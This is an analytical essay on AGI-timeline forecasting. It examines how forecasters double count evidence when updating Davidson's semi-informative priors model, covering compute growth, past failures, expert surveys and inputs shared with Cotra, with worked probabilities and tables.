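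The probabilities come from the usual formula, applied to factors of ten instead of 1% increases to keep the numbers small. At the central exchange rate, a 50% chance of AGI requires growth of 27.3 factors of ten, and 17.7 had passed without AGI by 2020. The conservative path adds 3.3 more, so the chance of AGI on that path is 3.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3), or about 7%.

Davidson gave the conservative and aggressive paths equal weight and arrived at 9.5%. The calendar-year figure was 4.2%, so growth in compute has already multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Suppose a forecaster adopts the 9.5% and then reads that compute is growing very fast. If the forecaster multiplies the odds by 2.4 again, the probability rises to 20%, and more than half of that comes from double counting.

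The same applies to someone who starts from the overall 8%, even though part of it comes from calendar-year trials. The weight on those trials represents the possibility that the extra growth makes no difference or that the yearly rate already includes it, and in either case the growth doesn't justify a further increase.

### What the training runs of 2026 add

A forecaster who has adopted a compute path should update only on departures from it. So far, compute has grown much faster than both the conservative and aggressive paths. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, almost the level the conservative path predicted for 2036. Steady growth along the aggressive path would have put the largest run at about 7 × 10^25 operations at the end of 2026, a seventh of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for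 leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

This is new information about compute, but its effect on the forecast depends on what happens next. If the largest run had followed the aggressive path exactly through 2026 without producing AGI, the chance of AGI in the remaining ten years would be 7.7%. With the largest run at Grok 4's level and the 2036 endpoint unchanged, the chance is 6.1%, because more of the trials have already failed and fewer are left.

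To bring the figure back to 7.7%, the forecaster would have to expect about 5 × 10^30 operations in 2036, or roughly $800 billion for a single training run at the assumed prices. Simply extending the fivefold growth for ten years isn't an option. It would lead to a training run costing about $750 trillion, several times the yearly output of the world economy. (All these figures leave out what AI systems can do in 2026, as the model is designed to, so they are not forecasts that anyone should adopt as they stand.)

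Other statistics on compute overlap only partly with the path. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The path already covers this growth to the extent that it makes larger training runs possible. But developers also use chips for small experiments and for serving customers. More experiments could bring AGI closer even without a record-breaking training run. A forecaster who thinks so has a reason to update that the model omits, but the update should reflect only the extra experiments, not the whole 3.3-fold growth.

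The largest run may also be a worse guide to progress than it seemed in 2020. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. The largest models may still have used more, as a reply in the thread pointed out. A model trained with 10^26 operations after Grok 4 would not count as a trial. This is a reason to give compute trials less weight, but not a reason to add compute growth to them a second time.

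### Growth as a sign of progress

A better argument for updating on growth after the model has counted it is that people join a field and invest in it partly because it is going well. Davidson acknowledges in an appendix that the recent increase in AI researchers is evidence of impressive progress, and that none of his trial definitions takes this into account. Under those definitions, a new researcher counts only as someone who might make a discovery.

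Growth means that more trials will take place, and it may also mean that each trial has a better chance of success than the forecaster thought. The model accounts only for the first effect. A forecaster who also infers the second is not double counting, as long as the likelihood ratio compares worlds with the same number of trials, since the prior already includes the extra trials. The ratio measures how much more probable such growth would be if AGI were near than if it were distant. It could easily be close to 1, because investors may also fund profitable products that bring AGI no closer.

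Two overlaps limit this argument further. First, successful fields in the past probably also grew partly because they were succeeding, so a base rate drawn from them may already include some of the signal. Second, most investors form their opinion of AI from what its systems can do, so once a forecaster has updated on those abilities, the investors' enthusiasm adds little evidence unless they know something the forecaster doesn't.

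The high-spending path raises the same issue. Davidson considered $100 billion plausible only if earlier investment had produced promising and profitable results. A forecaster who chooses that path because AI systems have become impressive has already used the systems' abilities to predict more trials. The forecaster can still treat those abilities as evidence that AGI is technically closer, since that is a separate inference, but the ratio for this evidence should exclude the effect of the investment the abilities will attract.

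### A late start-time combined with compute trials

The hardest case is a late start-time. Davidson considered the hypothesis that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as the human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find its faults. At an estimated 10^15 operations per second for the brain, that comes to about 10^21 operations. On this hypothesis, AGI was impossible until someone developed a system with that much compute, so the count of failed trials should begin there. (The start-time of 2000 for calendar-year trials rests on a similar idea.)

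GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as the threshold, so by 2020 compute had grown by only 2.5 factors of ten without producing AGI, compared with 17.7 when counting from 1956. Counting from the threshold alone raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 10% on the conservative path and from 12% to 17.5% on the aggressive one.

Growth in compute affects the forecast in two ways, but the same growth isn't counted twice. Growth up to the threshold of 10^21 operations only determines when the count of trials starts, which excludes most of the failures. After that, growth only adds trials, some of which had failed by 2020 while others were still to come.

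Let p be the unknown chance of success in each trial after the threshold, and let n be the number of those trials up to 2020. The probability of seeing no AGI by 2020 is (1 − p)^n. A forecaster who accepts the threshold can ignore earlier trials, because they were bound to fail whatever the value of p and so have a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two values of p.

The first-trial probability may need to change as well. The 1/300 came from giving AGI a 25% chance within 100 years of the field's founding. Suppose, in calendar years, that AGI had no chance before 2000. Only 56 of the first 100 years were then real trials, and keeping the 25% requires a yearly first-trial probability of 1/169. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

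16/(168 + 20 + 16) = 16/204

or 7.8%, compared with 4.8% for a start in 2000 with the rate left at 1/300. The forecaster has now discarded failures and raised the rate because of the same threshold. Both steps are legitimate, because ruling out the early years means that the 25% has to fit into the years that remain.

The completion times for the comparison fields run from the start of serious effort, so they include any early years in which success was out of reach. If such years were common, the 25% already allows for them and is reasonable to keep. If success was out of reach for much longer in AI than in those fields, the 25% should be lower, and 7.8% is too high.

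A late start-time can still lead to double counting if it is chosen because of recent progress. The estimate of the brain's computing power does not depend on how well AI is doing. But Davidson gave the late start-time half the weight in his compute trials because he found the hypothesis plausible if compute is an important driver of AI progress, and many people believe compute is important because of what large models have achieved. A forecaster who adopts the late start-time for that reason has already partly used those achievements as evidence, and should apply a smaller likelihood ratio when updating on them later. Raising the forecast again because AI "finally has enough compute" would clearly be double counting, since the start-time is already based on that fact.

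## The fact that AGI has not arrived yet

Double counting can also make AGI look too distant. A forecaster may choose a low first-trial probability because AI researchers have worked for decades without building AGI, and then count the same decades as failed trials.

Davidson separates two reasons for doubt. The first is that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in any particular year. This is evidence from other fields, so it belongs in the first-trial probability. The second is that nobody has built AGI since 1956, which is evidence from AI itself and belongs in the count of failures. The two are easy to confuse because anyone who chooses a first-trial probability today knows how AI's first decades turned out. The isolated forecaster in Davidson's thought experiment avoids this problem by choosing the probability in 1956.

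### Counting 64 failures twice

Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/50, Davidson's optimistic estimate. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(50 + 64), or 1/114, and the usual formula gives the chance of AGI by 2036 as

16/(49 + 64 + 16) = 16/129

or 12.4%. Another forecaster feels that 1/50 is too high after so many years without AGI and lowers it to 1/114. That is the right figure for 2021. But this forecaster enters it as the first-trial probability for 1956 and then subtracts for the 64 failures again, which gives

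16/(113 + 64 + 16) = 16/193

or 8.3%. The size of the error depends on the starting point.

| First-trial probability | Failures ignored | Failures counted once | Failures counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% | 11% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 8.3% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Someone who started out pessimistic learns little from 64 failures, so counting them twice does little harm. With one virtual success, the mistake cannot cut the odds by more than half. The effect is slightly worse with half a virtual success, because each failure then lowers the estimate further. For example, a starting estimate of 1/50 leads to a forecast of 8.0% when the failures count once and 4.9% when they count twice.

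The table also shows that the failures alone have a limited effect on the forecast. To get from a first-trial probability of 1/50 to a 1% chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster would have to count the same 64 failures about 24 times. Davidson concluded that the record of failure could at most justify an estimate somewhat below 5%, and that estimates near 1% come mainly from a low first-trial probability. A forecaster who gives 1% "because they have been trying for ages" probably has some other reason, and it would be better to state it.

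A forecaster can make the same mistake without a formula. Suppose they find 30 past projects that were still unfinished after 64 years, and 3 of them succeeded in the next 16. The base rate of 10% already describes projects that had gone as long as AI without success, just as the clinic's 10% described patients with a cough. Lowering the base rate because AI has gone 64 years without success would count those years twice.

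### Why early failures and a lower starting point are the same thing

Davidson proves that a forecaster who started at 1/10 and has seen ten failures holds the same beliefs as one who started at 1/20 and has seen none. Both give the next trial a 1/20 chance of success. They would also update identically on the result, which two forecasters who agree about the next trial need not do. After ten more failures, both are at 1/30.

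Each forecaster spreads belief over p, the unknown chance of success per trial. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)^(N−2). Every failure multiplies that weight by 1 − p, the probability of failing. A forecaster who starts at 1/10 therefore begins with weights proportional to (1 − p)^8 and, after ten failures, has weights proportional to (1 − p)^18. A forecaster who starts at 1/20 begins with those same weights, so the two would make the same forecasts whatever evidence came later.

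Starting with a first-trial probability of 1/N and then observing n failures gives the same forecast as starting afresh with a first-trial probability of 1/(N + n/v), where v is the number of virtual successes. A forecaster can therefore account for early history through the start-time or the first-trial probability, but doing both would count the same failures twice.

Davidson considers the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, so the count of failures should begin in 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever probability one starts with. But technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should count as much less than one trial. Weighting years by technological progress, measured by growth in French income per person, gives 139 trials before 1956. Weighting by world population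 gives 168, and by world economic growth 220.

With 139 early failures, a start at 1/100 in 5000 BC is equivalent to a start at 1/239 in 1956, as a note in Open Philanthropy's edition points out. Either way, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

16/(238 + 64 + 16) = 16/318

or 5.0%, compared with 8.9% for someone who starts at 1/100 in 1956 and ignores earlier history. A forecaster who moves the start-time back to 5000 BC and also lowers the first-trial probability to 1/239 gets 3.5%. (The note's general formula multiplies the early failures by v when it should divide by it. With one virtual success, this makes no difference.)

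### Several missing parts

A forecaster can also count the same record of failure more than once by dividing AGI into parts. In Davidson's example, each part has a first-trial probability of 1/2 and remains unsolved after 64 years. Laplace's rule then gives each part a 20% chance of being solved by 2036. If the parts are independent, the chance of solving all of them by then is 4% for two parts, 0.8% for three, and 0.03% for five.

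Whether this is double counting depends on what the forecaster knows. The fact that AGI has not arrived shows only that at least one part is missing. A forecaster who treats it as 64 failures for each of three parts counts one observation three times. If the forecaster has separate evidence that each part remains unsolved, there are three observations, and the calculation is legitimate if the difficulties of the parts are independent.

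That is a strong condition. Davidson points out that the answer would still be 0.8% if there had originally been 1,000 parts and researchers had solved 997 of them, because in the model success with one part does not change the chance of solving another. Real research problems often share an obstacle, such as a lack of computing power. If all three remaining parts were certain to be solved at the same time, knowing that all three are unsolved would add nothing to knowing that one is, and the chance would go back up to 20%.

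The start-time can also differ between parts. If researchers only began serious work on the three remaining parts in 2015, each has 5 failures by 2020 and a 73% chance of success by 2036. The chance that all three succeed is then 38%, even if they are fully independent. Counting from 1956 would add 59 failures to each part's record for years when no one was seriously working on it.

### Ruling out AGI by 2025

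Davidson's model leaves out what AI systems can do, so it gave AGI some chance of arriving in 2021 even though the systems of 2020 were plainly far from it. He suggested that anyone who thought the state of the field ruled out AGI for five years could condition the forecast on AGI not having arrived by 2025, instead of by 2020. This cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The cut is large because the model had put a lot of its probability on the early years. If q is the probability it gave to AGI between 2021 and 2025, then

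(8.0% − q)/(1 − q) = 4.6%

which makes q about 3.6%, nearly half of the original 8.0%.

In an appendix on other kinds of evidence, Davidson recommends lowering the probability of AGI in the next few years because current systems are far less capable than AGI. How much to lower it, and for how long, depends on the size of the gap, how fast systems are improving, how steady that progress will be and how confident the forecaster is in these judgments. But a forecaster who has already ruled out AGI by 2025 did so because of the same gap, so applying both corrections in full counts that evidence twice.

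In the calendar-year model, the 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036 consists of about 1.4% for 2021–2025, 1.3% for 2026–2030 and 1.5% for 2031–2036. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 judges that a gap as wide as the one then visible would be impossible if AGI were going to arrive by 2025, and half as probable if it were going to arrive in 2026–2030 as if it were going to arrive later or never. Updating on the gap once reduces the 4.2% to 2.2%, roughly halving the odds of AGI by 2036.

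Ruling out AGI by 2025 accounts for only part of that reduction and gives 2.9%. The forecaster can then apply the remaining discount to 2026–2030 and reach 2.2% again. But someone who goes from 4.2% to 2.9% and then halves the odds because systems are far from AGI ends up at about 1.5%. This counts the years up to 2025 twice, because the halving already included them.

The fact that systems are far from AGI has a smaller overlap with the failures before 2020, because it implies that AGI has not arrived. The likelihood ratio for this gap should therefore compare only worlds in which AGI had not arrived by 2020, some of which would have had systems close to AGI.

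The years to 2025 passed without AGI, so a judgement made about the field in 2021 is now a fact. The 4.6% already accounts for those five years, so a forecaster who adopts it today cannot lower it because of them. Only the failure to reach AGI since 2025 is new evidence. Any further discount for the near term has to be based on today's systems, since Davidson had in mind the gap between AI systems and AGI in 2020.

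### Updating the weights between models

Using the failures a second time was a mistake in the cases so far, but it is necessary when Davidson averages his models. The absence of AGI lowers the estimated chance of success inside each model and also shifts weight between the models. Davidson first thought that updating the weights was optional, but found that leaving them fixed leads to contradictions.

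His example is a red button. On one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a popping sound. On a rival theory, the button never makes a sound. Alex gives each theory a weight of 50% and never changes the weights. What is the probability that the first two presses both make a sound?

Alex can calculate the chance that both presses make a sound in two ways. The first is to average the chances under each theory. The chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if the button works and 0 if it is silent, so the average is 1/8. The second is to multiply the chances for each press. The first press has a 1/4 chance of making a sound, and so does the second because Alex's weights stay fixed, which gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Both calculations use Alex's probabilities but give different answers, so someone could offer Alex a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose Alex money.

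The contradiction disappears if Alex updates. A sound on the first press proves that the button works, so the second press has a 1/2 chance of making a sound. The probability of two sounds is then 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 by both calculations.

Silent presses are also evidence, and they are the closer parallel to AGI not having arrived yet. If Alex keeps the weights fixed, the chance of at least one sound in the first three presses comes out as 1 − (3/4)^3, or 58%, even though Alex is 50% sure that the button cannot make a sound. The correct answer is 1/2 × 7/8, or 44%, because each silent press should make Alex more confident that the button cannot make a sound.

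None of this counts a press twice, because a single application of Bayes' theorem changes both the estimates within models and the weights between them, as with Steele and Werndl's climate models.

The usual formula gives 64 failures in a row a probability of 12% if the starting probability is 1/10, 61% if it is 1/100 and 94% if it is 1/1000. If the three starting probabilities have equal weights at first, their weights after the 64 failures are 7%, 36% and 56%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

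Davidson also tested pairs of models, with half the initial weight on his central calendar-year model and half on one other. The largest change came from a compute model that treats one doubling of compute as equivalent to one doubling of total researcher-years, where his central case requires five doublings of compute. Compute had grown so much by 2020 that, under this model, AGI had roughly a 75% chance of arriving by then. The model's weight fell from 50% to 23%, which lowered the combined forecast for 2036 from 13% to 8.3%. The compute model with his central assumption fell only to 43%. A compute model with a late start-time rose to 55%, because it included very few failures.

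### Where updating the weights can still go wrong

The initial weights must not reflect the failures. Davidson says that a forecaster should not give a model a small initial weight on the grounds that it made AGI probable early on. In the example with three starting points, a forecaster might think 1/10 absurd given the last 64 years, and so begin with weights of 7%, 36% and 56%. Updating those weights on the 64 failures would reduce the forecast from 5.4% to 3.9%, and all of that reduction is double counting.

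The number of virtual successes can cause a milder version of the problem. Davidson chose it partly by asking how far a long run of failures should lower the estimate. If that judgement covers the total effect of failure, also updating the models' weights lowers the estimate too far. In his example with half a virtual success, 100 failures lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/500. Splitting the model into two equally weighted ones, which start at 1/200 and 1/600, keeps the initial average at 1/300, but the same failures now lower it to 1/550. In this case, a small correction, raising the number of virtual successes to 0.65, restores the original 1/500.

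A harder case is a model in which AGI is impossible. If that model starts with a weight of 20%, 64 failures raise its weight to 23% when the alternative model's first-trial probability is 1/300, but to 67% when it is 1/10. Davidson found 67% implausible and took this as a strong reason to choose a first-trial probability below 1/20, and a weak reason to choose one below 1/100.

Someone in 1956 could have fairly tested a prior by asking whether 64 years of failure would really make them two-thirds sure that AGI was impossible, and could have rejected a start at 1/10 if the answer was no. That reasoning doesn't depend on the failures having happened. But a forecaster today may be rejecting 1/10 because AGI seems possible and 64 years of failure show that it must be hard. The model's update on the failures already includes that inference, so using it to choose the prior as well would count the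 failures twice. This argument probably had little influence on Davidson's central 1/300, because he based it on other fields. For a forecaster with no other basis for choosing between 1/20 and 1/300, the argument would lower the probability of AGI by 2036 from 16% to 4.2%.

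## Expert optimism and forecasts that share inputs

Davidson drew his 1/300 mainly from the reference class of ambitious but feasible technologies. He relied largely on what experts believe to judge that AGI was feasible and so belonged in that class. A forecaster who later raises the probability of AGI because experts are optimistic may therefore count some of their optimism twice.

### How expert opinion enters the reference class

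In a supplement to his report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts say it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion say it may be possible within a number of decades. As evidence that AGI qualifies, he cites a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, a 2020 survey by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and the many organisations trying to build it.

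Experts often misjudge what is feasible, but the technologies they believe in probably still succeed more often than ambitious ideas in general. A base rate drawn only from technologies that experts believed in would already include that advantage.

Davidson's 11 examples are not quite such a sample, because he picked them for having succeeded. One is the standard model of particle physics, which he dates from 1895. Physicists then did not know electrons existed, so they could hardly have judged the theory feasible. The examples took 78 years on average, which would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson went down to 1/300 for several reasons. One is that AGI may be unusually ambitious. Another is that the list leaves out failed projects, which alone led him to cut the estimate by a factor of three.

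Expert belief affects the size of that cut. Davidson argues that the missing failures matter slightly less because experts consider AGI feasible, which makes it more like the successes on his list. Without the experts, he would presumably have made a larger cut. If the factor had been six, the first-trial probability would be 1/600 and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be

16/(599 + 64 + 16) = 16/679

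or 2.4%, compared with 4.2%. Davidson describes the effect as small, so the real difference is probably less than this.

Researchers' confidence also enters the prior through the definition of a trial. A calendar year counts as a trial only if the field makes a sustained effort, which Davidson treats as a sign of progress, or at least a sign that researchers expect it. The prior therefore already reflects some of the encouragement a forecaster might take from researchers not having given up.

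A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, a forum post that introduced Davidson's work, pointed out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in these reference classes, such as mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. If more experts take AGI seriously, that may be a good reason to give it a higher prior than mind reading, but a forecaster who does this has already used the experts' opinion and can't cite it again to raise the forecast.

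### Whether AGI is possible and when it will arrive

Davidson says his prior takes into account that most experts think AGI is possible, but not their beliefs about when it will arrive. In an appendix, he advises readers who trust expert surveys to raise their probabilities of AGI in the coming decades, since the surveys gave higher probabilities than he did.

This is consistent as long as the update uses only the dates. By the chain rule, the forecaster should ask how much more probable such dates are if AGI is near than if it is distant, assuming in both cases that experts think AGI is possible.

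An invented record of 1,000 ambitious technologies shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 of them arrived within 50 years of being proposed.

| | Arrived within 50 years | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| All proposed technologies | 100 | 900 |
| Experts thought it possible | 90 | 360 |
| Experts also expected it within a few decades | 60 | 180 |

Experts expected 60% of the successes within a few decades, but only 20% of the other technologies, so an early date considered alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. Among technologies that experts thought possible, the shares are 67% (60 of 90) and 50% (180 of 360), so the ratio is only 1.33. Much of an early date's apparent value as evidence comes from experts giving early dates only to technologies they think are possible.

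A forecaster who starts from technologies that experts thought possible has a base rate of 90/450, or 20%. The conditional ratio raises it to 25%, which matches the direct count of 60 successes among 240 technologies. The standalone ratio of 3 would instead raise the 20% to 43%.

The supplement's definition of feasibility blurs the distinction, because it requires some experts to expect the technology within decades. If the reference class contained only technologies in the last row, the base rate would already be 25% and the early dates would add nothing. Davidson's condition is looser, so unusually early or widespread expectations could still justify an update. But he uses the same two surveys to show that AGI is feasible in this sense and later to justify an update. The overlap probably had little effect on the 1/300, since no step in its derivation uses a particular date from the surveys,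 but it means the surveys are not entirely new evidence for someone who starts from that figure.

The respondents also knew that nobody had built AGI, and many of them must have known how fast computing power was growing. Their answers therefore already reflect much of the evidence behind Davidson's forecast. His advice to move towards the surveys limits the error from counting that evidence twice, because an average of 8% and, say, 20% can't exceed 20%. Treating the survey as an independent likelihood ratio could push the forecast above 20%.

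### The weight on impossibility

Davidson places a fairly small initial weight on AGI being impossible (10% in his central estimate). He defends this choice in response to the objection that his method would assign too much probability to events such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. He writes that most experts regard AGI as feasible in principle and that "many think it may be feasible in the next few decades". He adds that human beings prove that general intelligence can exist.

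The remark about the next few decades brings in the timeline beliefs that the prior was supposed to leave out. It also adds little to the argument, because experts who expect AGI within decades are already among those who regard it as feasible. At most, their dates suggest that they hold this view confidently.

The initial weight on AGI being impossible has little effect on the forecast for 2036. With calendar-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI is 3.2% if that weight is 20%, 3.7% if it is 10% and 4.2% if it is zero. Even if the experts' dates had persuaded Davidson to halve the weight from 20% to 10%, the chance would have risen by only about 15% in relative terms. The weight matters much more for forecasting whether AGI will ever arrive.

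### Discounting experts for past over-optimism

Some forecasters lower their estimates because AI researchers have a history of over-optimistic predictions. This can also be double counting, which makes AGI look too distant.

Suppose a researcher in 1965 predicted AGI by 1985. The prediction failed because nobody built AGI in those years, and Davidson's model already counts those years as failed trials, so the failed prediction is no extra evidence that AGI is hard. It bears on how far to trust such predictions, and should bring the likelihood ratio for today's expert forecasts closer to 1. If experts are just as likely to predict AGI within a few decades when it is distant as when it is near, the ratio is exactly 1 and the forecaster should stay at the prior. Lowering the probability of AGI below the prior would make sense only if expert optimism were more common when AGI is distant than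 when it is near, which is hard to believe.

The base rate may also include failed predictions. Davidson suggests a study that would collect ambitious technological predictions from about 1850 to 1920 and count how many came true. Suppose 20 out of 100 did. The resulting 20% already reflects people's tendency to predict too much, so a forecaster who halves the odds because such predictions usually fail would count that tendency twice and end up at 11%.

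Someone could make the same mistake with Davidson's 1/300, because he had already divided by three to allow for failed projects. Dividing by three again because "experts have believed in plenty of things that never worked" gives a first-trial probability of 1/900 and reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 1.6%. A further discount would make sense if the factor of three was too small, or if AI researchers had a worse record than experts in the comparison fields. In the second case, the discount should cover only the difference.

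### Inputs that Davidson shares with Cotra

When two forecasts agree, the value of the agreement depends on how much evidence they share. Suppose two people start from a base rate of 10%, and each arrives at 20% after studying some further evidence. If they studied the same evidence, someone who hears both forecasts should also say 20%. If their evidence was conditionally independent, each person's evidence multiplied the odds by 9/4, and the combined odds are

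1/9 × 9/4 × 9/4 = 9/16

or a probability of 36%.

In his appendix, Davidson also invites readers to update towards a draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra if they find it convincing. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system and when developers could afford it, basing the compute estimate partly on comparisons with brains and evolution. Davidson described Cotra's probabilities for the coming decades as slightly higher than his own. But he had already used several of Cotra's numbers, along with an estimate of the brain's computing power by another colleague, Joe Carlsmith.

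| Input | Value | Source | Use in Davidson's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the price of compute, 1956–2020 | Factor of 100 billion | Cotra | Number of failed compute trials |
| Fall in the price of compute, 2020–2036 | Factor of 100 | Cotra | Number of future compute trials |
| Highest spending on one training run by 2036 | $100 billion | Cotra | Aggressive compute path |
| Computation in animal nervous systems throughout evolution | 10^41 operations | Cotra | First-trial probability |
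| Computing power of the human brain | 10^15 operations per second | Carlsmith | First-trial probability and late start-time |

The two biological estimates let Davidson set the first-trial probability for compute trials without going through the growth of research. A brain at Carlsmith's rate performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years. Davidson's "lifetime" version of the model gives AGI even odds of arriving by the time the largest system uses that much compute. His "evolutionary" version gives even odds by 10^41 operations and starts counting at the late threshold of 10^21. Even odds therefore take 20 factors of ten. About 2.5 had passed by 2020, and the conservative path adds 3.3 by 2036, so the chance of AGI is

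3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3)

or 13%. Davidson also considered a version that spreads 80% of the probability evenly over those 20 factors of ten.

Estimates of the compute needed for AGI are on his list of excluded evidence, and he acknowledged that the biological versions departed somewhat from the spirit of the report. He included them because their results were broadly similar to those of his other method, which seemed to make the findings more robust. The agreement is weaker support than it seems because every version uses Cotra's price forecast. The table shows the results on the conservative spending path if the price of compute falls only tenfold by 2036.

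| Method for compute trials | Price falls 100-fold | Price falls 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from research growth | 7% | 5% |
| Lifetime | 9% | 6% |
| Evolutionary | 13% | 9% |
| Even spread | 15% | 10% |

All four forecasts fall by a little under a third. If Cotra's price forecast was wrong, they were all wrong in the same direction, and comparing the forecasts would not have revealed the error.

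The biological versions also make up a larger share of Davidson's overall forecast than of its initial weight. In the central estimate, the lifetime version starts with a weight of 10% and the evolutionary version 15%. After the update for AGI's absence, the two together contribute nearly half of the 8% chance of AGI by 2036, because they give higher probabilities than the other versions and the evolutionary one has few failures to account for. Removing both and repeating the calculation lowers the chance to about 5%.

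The biological estimates have already multiplied the odds by about 1.5, so a forecaster who wants to give Cotra's report its full effect should start from about 5%. Starting from 8% and multiplying the odds by 1.5 again would count the same estimates twice and give about 11%. Part of the first increase comes from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, which the late start-time relies on. Cotra's method also depends on estimates of the brain's computation, so that part overlaps too.

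Davidson and Cotra both used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings, in a period when total AI researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson used this to justify his exchange rate of five doublings of compute to one doubling of research. Cotra used it to estimate how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for transformative AI.

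Faster algorithmic progress brings AGI closer in Cotra's model. In Davidson's, it gives growth in compute less weight relative to research. With ten doublings instead of five, the 7% on the conservative path falls to 4.4%. An error in OpenAI's figure would move the two forecasts further apart, so it can't explain their agreement.

Cotra's report still contains much that Davidson did not use, including an estimate of how much data a large model would need for training and a range of possible compute requirements between those of a human lifetime and those of evolution. Davidson used the biological quantities only to set the point at which AGI has even odds. A forecaster convinced by Cotra's reasoning about the compute requirement can update on it, but should not also update on cheaper compute and higher spending, which Davidson's 8% already reflects.

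### Surveys of people who have seen recent models

The respondents to the older surveys answered years before GPT-3, so their forecasts say almost nothing about today's models. More recent surveys overlap heavily with those models. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as members of the public. Results from April and May 2026 appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). (Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.)

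The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI applies only if most of its members agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying these medians gives very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The two-part question separates the dates for AGI from the doubt about whether it will arrive this century, which makes it useful to someone whose prior already reflects the belief that AGI is possible. The dates still don't transfer directly to Davidson's forecast, because the panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may, however, cost up to five times as much as human labour.

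The Forecasting Research Institute also asked in summer 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. New models released between the two surveys were presumably a major reason. A forecaster who has already updated on those models can't treat the experts' revision as separate evidence.

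Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% probability of AGI by 2036 and decides that the abilities of recent models have a likelihood ratio of 3. A new survey considered alone would have a ratio of 4. If the respondents were reacting largely to the same models, the survey's ratio *given* the models might be only 4/3. The combined ratio is then 4, which raises the probability to 17%. Multiplying 3 by 4 would raise it to 39%.

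The survey's conditional ratio can still exceed 1, because some respondents work at AI companies and may have seen unreleased systems, and others may understand the public results better than the forecaster does. Another wave of the same panel will usually add less, because many of the same people answer again. Estimates of AI risk have this problem too.

The order of events also matters. When the 2026 survey opened on April 20, the evaluation organisation METR had found that the longest software tasks an AI model could complete with 80% success took a skilled person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

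Respondents who answered before May 8 could not have used that result, so it was new evidence relative to their forecasts. But they had already expected the time horizon to more than double by December. Steady exponential growth towards the median forecast would have reached 3.1 hours in early December, so Mythos was about seven months ahead of the experts' expectations. Someone who had adopted the panel's forecasts should have updated only on that seven-month lead, not on the whole increase from 1.5 hours.

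## Recent progress in trend lines

Recent progress can enter a forecast through survey respondents' answers, or through a single number in a historical prior, as it did in Davidson's. Many newer forecasts extend a trend line fitted to recent AI systems, so recent progress is their base rate. The line's slope already reflects everything that drove progress in the fitted years, whether or not the forecaster knows the causes.

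### An ImageNet result inside the prior

Davidson meant to leave out what AI systems can do, but he used the ImageNet result to equate five doublings of compute with one doubling of research. He conceded that his own rules did not strictly allow this, because his hypothetical forecaster, isolated since 1956, would not know how well image classifiers perform.

The exchange rate matters a good deal. These are the results on the conservative spending path.

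| Doublings of compute worth one doubling of research | Growth in compute needed for even odds of AGI | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 factors of ten | 13% |
| 5 | 27.3 factors of ten | 7.0% |
| 10 | 54.7 factors of ten | 4.4% |

Faster algorithmic progress lowers the forecast because it raises the exchange rate. At an exchange rate of 1, each of the 299 years that a comparison field needs for even odds is worth a 4.3% rise in compute. At a rate of 10, each is worth a 52% rise, so AI's actual growth in compute looks smaller by comparison. The calculation leaves out the direct contribution of better algorithms to AGI, because a compute trial counts only the operations that the largest system used.

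Newer data would lower the forecast further. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated that better algorithms multiply the value of a given amount of compute by about 3.5 each year. If total AI research still grew by 11% a year, it would double in 6.6 years, during which algorithms would improve by the equivalent of 12 doublings of compute. An exchange rate of 12 gives a 3.9% chance of AGI by 2036. It would be odd to lower the forecast because algorithms are improving quickly, and odder still to then raise it for the same reason.

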